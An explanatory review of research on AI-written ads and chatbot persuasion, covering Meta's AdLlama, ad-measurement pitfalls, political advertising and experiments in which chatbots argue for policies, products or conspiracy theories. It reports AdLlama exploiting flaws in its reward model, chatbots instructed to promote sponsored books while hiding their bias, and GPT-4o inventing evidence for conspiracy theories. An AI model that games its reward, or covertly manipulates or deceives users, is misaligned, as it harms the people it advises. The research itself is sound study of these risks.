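Meta's Text Generation tool uses a language model to suggest rewrites of an advertiser's ad. The advertiser can run up to five versions at once, and Meta's delivery system favours the ones that do best. The first release, in November 2023, used a small version of Meta's Llama 2 model. Engineers trained it to imitate example rewrites, without any data on whether people clicked on the ads. A larger language model had written the examples by following instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question", and contractors later added more.

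Jiang and colleagues took their training data from old ads. Advertisers had long tested several human-written texts against each other while keeping the image, title and targeting the same. Meta knew each text's click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times the ad appeared. Any two texts for the same ad therefore make a training example, in which the text with the higher rate is the winner. The researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that had appeared at least 2,000 times, which gave them about 7 million pairs.

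They used the pairs to train a reward model that gives each text a score, r. The difference between two scores translates into a probability:

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of winning, and a text that scores half a point higher than the other has a 62% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the actual results as probable as possible under the model. On pairs it had not seen before, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy was low partly because the labels are noisy. For a text with 2,000 views and a true click-through rate of 3%, the measured rate typically differs from the true rate by about 0.4 percentage points through chance alone, so some texts labelled as winners were no better than the losers.

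In the last stage the language model writes an ad, the reward model scores it, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring texts more likely. The full objective has two penalties:

reward = r − β × (drift from the original model) − α × (length of the text)

Drift measures how far the new model's word probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β and α set how much each penalty counts. The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write overly long ads. Even so, the score kept rising after the ads started to become repetitive or irrelevant, because the model was exploiting flaws in the reward model. Jiang and colleagues dealt with this by stopping training early. They monitored a second reward model, trained on different data, and asked people to compare a small number of texts.

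AdLlama optimises each ad separately, so it lacks the incentive that led the simulated recommender to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It also learned in one pass from old records rather than by testing new texts on live users.

In a ten-week trial from 16 February to 25 April 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an improved version of the imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Those with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, roughly 3.3% against 3.1%, or two more clicks per thousand views. The standard error they report implies a 95% confidence interval from a little under 1% to about 13%, so it is fairly certain that AdLlama raised the click-through rate, but not by how much.

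Some of the gain may have come from the number of ad variations rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama made the same number of ads as the others but 18.5% more variations, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that the advertisers liked the suggestions. The delivery system favours whichever variation does best, so giving it more to choose from could raise the click-through rate by itself. The trial also compared two language models, so it doesn't show how much either one improves on a good copywriter's work.

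Advertisers mostly want sales, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are only a stand-in for sales. They trained on clicks because purchases are so rare that the purchase rate is a much noisier signal. The trial's main result is also about clicks.

### Why clicks and sales overstate influence

Suppose Ana has already decided to buy bicycle lights. The ad delivery system detects that she has been reading reviews and shows her an ad for a shop that sells them. She clicks and buys. The shop's records now contain an ad followed by a click and a sale, although she would have bought the lights anyway. The system's predictions are meant to find people like Ana, so as the predictions improve, the system will collect more sales that would have happened without the ad.

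In a hypothetical example, a shop's ad reaches 10,000 people, of whom 300 would have bought anyway, and persuades 10 more to buy. Among 10,000 people the system didn't pick, 100 buy. Comparing the two groups credits the ad with 210 sales (310 minus 100), 21 times the true figure. To measure the ad's effect, the shop needs a control group of people whom the system would also have picked but who never see the ad.

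Meta offers this kind of experiment as a "Lift test". *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) explains that people in the control group go through the same auction as everyone else, but if the advertiser's ad wins, the system removes it at the last moment and shows the runner-up. Both groups are therefore selected in the same way, so the effect of selection cancels out when they are compared.

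Instead of running an experiment, many advertisers try to correct for selection statistically, by comparing people who saw the ad with similar people who did not. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Close Enough?*, tested two such methods against 663 large experiments at Facebook. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, which is more than most advertisers have. For outcomes at the end of the path to a sale, such as purchases, the median experiment found that ads raised the rate by 5%, while the two statistical methods gave medians of 24% and 64%. For early steps, such as visits to a web page, the experiments found a median rise of 29%. Even in proper experiments, then, ads will tend to look more powerful to advertisers who count visits than to those who count sales.

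The problem is severe because an ad can be profitable while changing the behaviour of very few people. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) give the example of an ad that costs half a cent per viewer, for a product that earns $30 profit per sale. The ad pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the people who see the ad were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than the people who don't, that difference due to selection is 600 times the effect the ad needs to break even.

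Their evidence comes from 25 field experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, which had spent $2.8 million on the ads. In a typical retail campaign, advertising cost 14 cents a person. To earn a healthy 25% return it had to raise sales by 35 cents a person, on an average of $7. But most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot, so the standard deviation of sales was $75. The effect of this very successful campaign would be

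0.35 / 75 ≈ 0.005 SD

An experiment with a million people in each group would probably detect the effect, but one with 100,000 in each would miss it about three times out of four. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), reports that the median confidence interval for the return on a campaign was more than 100 percentage points wide. The study covered big, established firms, so its results may not carry over to small firms or new products, where people might have more to learn from an ad.

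Advertising can therefore be very profitable while leaving almost everyone unchanged, so its profits are poor evidence that it strongly influences any one person.

Experiments that compare one ad with another have a further weakness. In what Meta calls an A/B test, users are randomly made eligible for one ad or another, but the delivery system still chooses which eligible users see it. If ad A appeals to students and ad B to pensioners, the system will show A to more students and B to more pensioners. Burtch and colleagues call this "divergent delivery" and measured it in 181,890 A/B tests, using 86 characteristics of the people who saw the ads. The two audiences differed by more than 0.2 SD in 22% of the comparisons, against 0.16% in 3,204 Lift tests. Most of these researchers work for Meta at least part-time, and they argue that divergent delivery is useful because advertisers want to know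 how an ad will perform in practice with the system's help. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) similarly says that A/B tests are fine for choosing an ad to run on the same platform with the same settings, but don't isolate the effect of the ad itself.

Divergent delivery may also affect AdLlama. The paired texts in its training data had the same targeting settings, but they could still have reached different audiences. Some texts may have got more clicks because the system showed them to people who were more likely to click. The ten-week trial randomised advertisers but not who saw each ad, so part of the 6.7% gain could also have come from differences in audience.

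### Matching ads to personality

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, many people came to believe that ads tailored to a person's psychology could influence them in ways that ordinary ads could not. The best-known evidence comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), for which Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people, mostly on Facebook.

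Facebook let advertisers target people by what they had "liked", but not by personality. The researchers used a separate database of millions of users' likes and personality test results to learn which likes went with which traits. People who had liked the science-fiction series "Stargate", for instance, tended to be introverted, while those who had liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. In the first campaign, for a British beauty retailer, the researchers wrote some ads for introverted women and some for extraverted women, and showed both kinds to both audiences.

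| | Women reached | Clicks | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad matched the audience | 1,576,505 | 5,210 | 238 | 15 |
| Ad did not match | 1,553,488 | 5,136 | 152 | 10 |

Women who saw a matching ad were 1.54 times as likely to buy, which amounted to 5 extra purchases for every 100,000 women reached. They were no more likely to click, so a system trained on clicks, as AdLlama was, would not have learned from this campaign that matching increases purchases.

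The second campaign advertised a crossword app to people who were high or low in openness, the trait of preferring novelty to convention. Matching the ads to this trait raised installations by 31%, and nearly all of the increase came from people low in openness. In the third, Matz and colleagues found that a puzzle game's existing target audience was rather introverted, so they replaced the company's energetic slogan with one about winding down after a hard day. Installations rose by about 15%. That audience saw no ad written for extraverts, so this campaign alone can't show whether the new slogan worked because it suited introverts or because it was more appealing in general. The researchers report further analyses suggesting that general appeal was not the whole explanation.

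Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook's delivery system, rather than chance, had decided who saw which ad. Showing both ads to both audiences does rule out some other explanations for why matched ads did better than mismatched ones, such as one ad being better overall or one audience being keener on cosmetics. But matched ads could also do better because the delivery system picks different people within an audience for each ad, as delivery systems do. In the crossword campaign, the ad for open-minded people reached 29,277 people in the audience it suited and only 8,926 in the other, which at least shows how uneven delivery was.

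In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and her co-authors agreed that such algorithms can threaten field studies in general, but thought the algorithms were unlikely to have produced this pattern of results. Sharp and colleagues argued that the findings refute psychological targeting, and Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) disputed this in *Reply to Sharp et al*. The large study by Burtch and colleagues has since made the objection from Eckles and colleagues look stronger, because it found that unequal audiences are common in tests of this general kind, but it can't show what happened in 2017. A Lift test for each combination of ad and audience would do more to settle the question, because each combination would have its own control group.

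Language models have removed one practical obstacle, the cost of writing a separate ad for every type of person. In one experiment from *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), participants read AI-written iPhone ads, each aimed at a different personality trait. For the ad aimed at extraverts, a person one standard deviation more extraverted was willing to pay $33 more for the phone. For the ad aimed at open-minded people, the difference was $19, which was not statistically significant. Participants only stated a price and did not have to pay it.

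### Political advertising

Political campaigns have the same tools as shops, but they usually have to change attitudes as well. The older evidence suggests that ads change attitudes only slightly. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 US presidential race in 59 survey experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an ad changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The researchers compared attack ads with positive ones and swing states with safe ones, for example, but found no conditions in which ads worked much better.

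Even if no ad works much better than the rest for everyone, a campaign might gain by showing each person the ad that works best on people like them. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested this in survey experiments. The researchers tried out a set of ads in advance, used machine learning to predict which would persuade whom, and compared the result with simpler strategies such as showing everyone the best ad overall. When all the ads concerned the same policy, microtargeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive. But the advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies studied, and targeting people by more than one characteristic brought no further gain. A 70% gain is also small in absolute terms when the ads have small effects. If the best single ad moves support by 2 percentage points, for example,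 microtargeting would move it by 3.4.

The effects are even smaller in the field. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*, evaluated an eight-month, $8.9 million campaign in 2020 that urged persuadable voters in five swing states to vote for Joe Biden and against Donald Trump. It had no detectable effect on overall turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

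Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough study of online political ads, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. They worked with Meta to remove all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers for the six weeks before the 2020 election, while other volunteers kept their ads. On Facebook, another group lost only the ads that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters or visitors to their websites. The sample included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users.

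Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, turnout, donations or opinions of Trump. The confidence intervals exclude any effect on polarisation larger than 0.043 SD, which is about one point on the 100-point scale with an SD of 25 used earlier. They also exclude effects above 0.024 SD on Trump's favourability and above about 0.7 percentage points on turnout. Removing just the targeted ads appeared to shift some votes towards Trump, but the result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. If the loss of targeted ads had caused the shift, removing all the ads should have produced it too, but it did not.

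How the campaigns used the ads limits what this null result can show. Allcott and colleagues found that Democrats mostly saw Democratic ads and Republicans mostly saw Republican ones. Of the ads for presidential candidates, 46% were for fundraising and only 26% were for persuasion. The median Facebook user in the comparison group saw about nine political ads a week. The study is therefore strong evidence that the ads campaigns bought in the last weeks of a bitter and heavily covered election changed very little. It is weaker evidence about a campaign aimed at winning over the other side, or one that began a year earlier on a subject nobody had an opinion about.

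The ads may still have been worth buying, because an effect too small to matter to almost any individual can pay for itself, as it did for the retailers that Lewis and Rao studied. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the same researchers estimate that an extra $1,000 of spending brought in at most 8.7 votes from people who would otherwise not have voted. Earlier research estimated that television ads brought in about six votes per $1,000.

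Two other studies from 2026 report bigger effects but used weaker methods. For *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) had volunteers install software that recorded every ad they saw before the 2016 election, then looked up whether the volunteers had voted. Undisclosed groups, some of them Russian, had bought ads that told people to boycott the election or gave false voting instructions. Non-white voters in minority-majority counties of swing states received the most. After the researchers balanced the two groups on 35 characteristics, turnout was just under 2% lower among people who had seen such ads than among people who had not.

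Kim and colleagues correctly argue that people don't choose which ads they see, so self-selection can't explain the gap. But the advertiser and the platform chose who saw them, and may have chosen people who were already less likely to vote. Gordon and colleagues could not remove that kind of bias with more than 5,000 characteristics per person, so adjusting for 35 may well leave some of it. Experiments on ordinary campaign ads, however, are weak evidence about ads containing lies about how to vote. Nobody could ethically run a trial of those, so observational evidence may be the best available.

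*Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (2026) covers 48 quasi-experiments, which compare groups without full random assignment. The ads gave people information on disputed topics such as climate change and the security of the 2020 election. People in the treatment groups were on average 2.8 times more likely to answer a later poll in line with the ad, and for climate change a difference remained after 229 days. The poll questions covered exactly what the ad had explained, and beliefs of that kind are much easier to shift than party loyalty. The result suggests that people who seldom read the news can learn a specific fact from paid messages, and that some of them remember it months later.

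### Advertising inside a chatbot

A person can scroll past an ad in a feed, but a chatbot that recommends products could put the advertising into the advice itself. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, note that large companies had begun experimenting with sponsored content in AI products by early 2026, after earlier descriptions of chat advertising as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". Running the models is expensive, and revenue has not kept up with use. In surveys they cite, 30 to 45% of American consumers already used generative AI to research or compare products, and about 23% had made a purchase with its help in December 2025.

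In January and February 2026, Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, telling them they would receive it. For each participant, the software randomly marked one in five results as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. The last column of the table gives the share of the named books that were sponsored, counting people who had noticed nothing as zero.

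| How the system promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

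Placing sponsored books at the top of the search page barely raised the share of people who chose one above the 20% expected by chance. Moving the same promotion into a chatbot did not change the rate significantly. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people nearly tripled it, with about the same effect for all five models.

The chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly and explained why they suited the particular reader. They played down the other books by attaching caveats or describing them in a flat sentence or two, and these two habits were the best predictors of whether a person chose a sponsored title. This is only a correlation. The chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation, so it might partly reflect which tactics different customers prompted them to use. Made-up claims were rare, appearing about 3 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in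 others, so a rule against false claims would still allow most of these tactics.

Labels helped people notice the promotion but hardly changed what they chose. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Labels may still help, since the reported standard errors are compatible with a true reduction of as much as 12 points, and the researchers recruited the group with labels a few weeks after the group without them. But most of the chatbot's effect on choices persisted despite a warning at the start and a visible label on every promoted book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the way the chatbot was arguing. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) reports a similar result for political ads matched to readers' personalities.

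When the chatbot concealed its bias, its success fell by about a third because it had to tone down its sales talk. But only 14.6% of people reported any bias, and the sponsored books still did almost twice as well as on the search page. A company worried about its reputation might prefer this approach despite the lower success.

To gauge how much participants had changed their minds, the researchers offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction. The results fit equally well with participants having only weak preferences between the books. Most preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so they can't have cared very much which one they got. Each search by the chatbot returned five books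 that all fitted the request, and switching a person from one to another may not require a change in taste. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, and by only 1 point among those who had used the search page.

The 61.2% therefore measures how easily a trusted adviser can settle a choice that matters little to the person making it. The result might differ for a car or a pension, or on a tenth visit to the same shop, by which time the customer could have come to trust the chatbot more or begun to suspect it. The sales chatbots could also have been made more effective. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, whereas a real advertiser would have matched them to the reader. The models were also only following a written instruction, and had not been trained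 on sales in the way that AdLlama was trained on clicks.

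## What persuasion experiments with chatbots show

Other researchers have studied politics instead of books, having chatbots argue about immigration, taxes and presidential candidates. One team also trained a model on records of which conversations had changed people's minds, much as Meta trained AdLlama on records of which ads got clicks.

### How far one conversation moves an opinion

For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three survey experiments with British adults, collecting 76,977 completed responses. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models and rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular stance, drawn from a set of 707 balanced between left and right. A control group chatted about something non-political,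 such as cats or working from home. Participants could leave after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and took nine minutes.

Averaged over all the versions tested, the chatbots moved people 9.4 points towards the assigned stance. Much of this effect comes from simply reading arguments. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than the message did. For the larger GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6.

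*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds. One video argued that state colleges should offer immigrants without legal status the lower fees that residents pay. It raised the share of participants who agreed by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four models from 2025 raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for a video. That estimate is less certain because a technical fault blanked out the video, so the researchers took its effect from an earlier study. The earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), found no evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet persuaded people better than campaign videos, so the advantage over ads seems to be recent.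 The conversations also take more of people's time than the videos, since the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words over seven turns.

People's opinions of famous politicians may be harder to change than their opinions of policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in Nature, in which more than 2,000 Americans talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Lin and colleagues also studied elections in Canada and Poland, using 12 models across the three countries. The 2016 campaign ads that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested moved a candidate's rating by the equivalent of a little over 1 point on that scale. That would make the chatbot about three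 times as persuasive as an ad, but Chen and colleagues warn that it is hard to compare effects across studies with different participants and settings.

### A reward model for changing minds

Anyone who wants to train a model to persuade must first collect measurements of people's attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues had collected them in their first experiment, and they built a reward model from them in four steps:

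1. They took 56,283 conversations for which they knew the person's opinion before and after.
2. They cut each conversation off after its first turn, its second turn and so on, so that a single conversation gave several training examples.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read each fragment and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. It also had to predict the person's next reply and how the person would rate the conversation, which made it less likely to latch on to accidents in the data.
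4. In the later experiments, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies to every message from a participant. The reward model scored them all, and the software sent the one with the highest score.

If h is the conversation so far and c is a candidate reply, the rule is

chosen reply = the c with the highest r(h, c)

where r is the predicted effect on the person's opinion by the end of the conversation. Suppose Ana says that a new cycle lane will ruin the local shops. One draft reply gives sales figures from streets that already have cycle lanes, and another tells a story about a child who can now ride to school. If the reward model predicts a final shift of 9 points after the figures and 6 after the story, Ana receives the figures and never sees the other drafts.

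This applies the advertising method to agreement instead of clicks. But Meta used its reward model to retrain the model that writes, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues left the writing model unchanged and only filtered its drafts. They also had far less data, because they had to question people to get it. The system optimises over a single conversation, so it can select a reply that sets up a later argument, but it does not optimise for what Ana thinks next week.

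With Meta's open-weight Llama models, the reward model added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, benefited especially, with its effect rising from about 6 to 9 points. Hackenburg and colleagues say this matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and conclude that people with few resources could build highly persuasive systems. However, their small system used a specially trained GPT-4o to choose every reply, so the whole system was much larger than the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the replies.

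Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, on an average of 9.8. The researchers suggest that a heavily trained commercial model produces drafts that resemble one another, so the reward model has less to choose between. They also trained Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations and found no significant gain. In Meta's trial of AdLlama, training against a reward model had also worked better than imitating examples.

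### Size, facts and accuracy

Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than many people had feared. Each tenfold increase in the computation used for a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's further training were 3.5 points apart, which is more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

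They also gave the models eight different instructions. The most effective, to supply facts and evidence, moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own views before arguing, both techniques that human campaigners use, did worse than the bare instruction. Across the eight instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from the instruction to supply facts and evidence, and it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

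The chatbots also became less accurate when they made more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues had another language model check 466,769 claims against the web, after confirming that its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The reward model also lowered accuracy, by about 2 percentage points among the Llama models, although it was not designed to favour falsehoods.

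The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, not the source of the persuasion. When the researchers told one Llama model to make up information, it persuaded people no better than before. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the comparison is weak evidence about how persuasive a model that lies freely would be.

The researchers estimated what an operator could achieve by combining the best model, instruction, training and use of personal data. Chatbots with the most persuasive combinations moved people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among those who started out opposed. About 30% of the claims these chatbots made were inaccurate.

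### What personal data adds

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of using personal data. They told some models the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, trained others on conversations that included such details along with age, party and ideology, and gave the same information to the reward model. On average, personalisation added 0.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.6) to an effect of 8.5. No method added more than 1 point.

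Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar conclusion in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Their language model changed people's attitudes, but neither customised messages nor conversation worked significantly better than generic messages. Personalisation did help in other experiments, including the one with iPhone ads written for extraverts. When Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had GPT-4 debate people online, it was clearly more persuasive than human debaters only when they gave it details such as its opponent's age and politics.

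These results conflict less than they appear to. A smaller experiment would easily miss a gain of 0.4 points, or the extra 3 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found for conversation. Also, a chatbot with no file on Ana still learns about her as they talk. Once she mentions the shops, it can answer her worry about them. The experiments therefore measure only what a file adds to a conversation that is already personal.

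These experiments also leave out the most valuable use of personal data in advertising, which is deciding whom to target. The researchers assigned people and issues at random, so the chatbots could not choose the people or issues with which they would be most persuasive.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders. Each side argued for one of ten British policies, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a person. To strengthen the human side, the researchers recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the policies, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

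| Persuader | Points moved, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

Coached debaters practised against the AI and could look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was not statistically significant. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked with the different groups of humans.

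The AI's advantage came largely from how fast it could write. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the AI had to match the debaters' length and pace, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The experiment therefore shows a large advantage in live text chat, under rules that stopped people from pasting in prepared answers. The advantage could be smaller in speech, where 294 words take about two minutes to say.

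The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). A reward model trained on people's reactions would do little to penalize falsehoods if people don't notice them.

### From opinions to signatures and donations

Advertisers want people to buy something, and political movements usually want them to act as well as agree. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition, asylum seekers' right to work and the treatment of pigs. The chatbots had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. A signature counted only if the person opened the petition page, entered a name and email address,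 and submitted the form.

Talking with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and 19.7 in the second. It also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition by about 8 pence on average. The study of expert persuaders included a similar test, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence.

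These large effects on behaviour did not track the effects on attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and eight persuasion strategies in the second. Those that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the correlations between the two effects were 0.05 and 0.18. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because with eight strategies a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and all eight had similar effects on signing, between 16 and 24 points. It is more telling that supplying facts about the issue was the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for winning signatures.

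The likely reason is that attitudes and signing changed in different people. In exploratory analyses, attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. Much advertising similarly prompts people who are already inclined to act. Spreading a worldview requires persuading people who don't already hold it, so a high rate of clicks or signatures could be a misleading measure of whether a campaign is winning converts.

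### Arguing for conspiracy theories

On most policies, a chatbot can find true and relevant facts for either side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied conspiracy theories, where one side is usually wrong, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Automated fact-checking in the first three experiments rated 91% of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

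| Chatbot | Told to promote the theory | Told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

On average, the chatbot was not much more persuasive when it debunked the theory than when it promoted it. Participants rated its arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than its arguments against it. But debunking produced large changes more often. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

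OpenAI's ordinary safeguards had little effect on standard GPT-4o, which tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, but the later GPT-5.2 almost always refused. A simple instruction to be truthful cut the share of clearly false claims in conversations promoting the theory from 23% to 6% and removed most of the increase in belief, while debunking stayed about as effective.

This result seems to conflict with the finding that the Llama model gained nothing from making things up. The topics probably explain the difference. A model arguing for higher taxes has plenty of real evidence to use, whereas one arguing for a false conspiracy theory soon runs out and has to invent some. The remaining 4.6 points suggest that a chatbot can still mislead people a little with mostly accurate claims, perhaps by omitting relevant facts.

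After each conversation in which a chatbot promoted a belief, the researchers told participants that it had misled them and had a second chatbot rebut its false claims. One participant in the second experiment began 49% sure that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. Standard GPT-4o's invented evidence raised this to 99%, and the correction lowered it to 10%. On average, correction reduced belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, leaving people less convinced than at the start. Conditions were ideal for correction, though, because it came at once, reached everyone and included an admission of deceit. A real campaign would offer none of these. Because everyone was corrected, the experiments also cannot show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

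An exploratory finding from the first experiment is the closest any of these experiments came to detecting a change of worldview. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversations had not discussed moved in the same direction as belief in the one they had. However, Costello and colleagues measured this change straight after the conversation, and conspiracy theories may be unusually closely linked, since each draws on the same distrust of officials and experts.

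### What is left months later

In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of the initial effect remained a month after people talked with GPT-4o. The study of expert persuaders asked 2,782 participants the same questions again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about a seventh. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment were given another £1 after about four and a half months, neither AI nor human persuaders had any detectable effect on how much they donated.

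Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, a common worry when people answer the same question twice within half an hour. This argument is convincing for the 1.9 points that lasted, but some of the other 11 points could still have been politeness or the passing influence of whatever people had read last.

A campaign could talk to the same person many times, but none of these experiments tests whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, whether they fade as quickly as the effect of the first, or whether people start to get annoyed. An eight-week field experiment that slipped arguments into people's everyday use of a chatbot comes closer to the conditions of such a campaign.

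### What the design leaves out

Researchers paid the participants in these experiments, at about £12 an hour in the 2026 studies. Few people would spend nine or fourteen minutes debating tax policy with a chatbot unpaid, and the researchers regard attention as the main obstacle to using such systems on the public. Suppose a campaign offers a chatbot to a whole town, and 2% of residents talk with it for as long as the paid participants did. If those residents move 13 points, the average effect across the town (the intention-to-treat effect) is 0.26 points. After ten months, it would be about 0.04 points if it declined at the rate seen in the follow-up. People who volunteer for a political conversation may also already agree with the campaign, which would leave fewer minds to change.

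Participants usually heard only one side. In an election, opponents would run their own chatbots, and friends and newspapers would also respond. Costello's corrections are the only test here of how a reply changes the original effect. They more than reversed it, although under favourable conditions. If both sides have equally good chatbots, their effects could largely cancel out. A campaign would keep more of its advantage if its rivals had no chatbots, or if it reached people on a subject nobody else was discussing.

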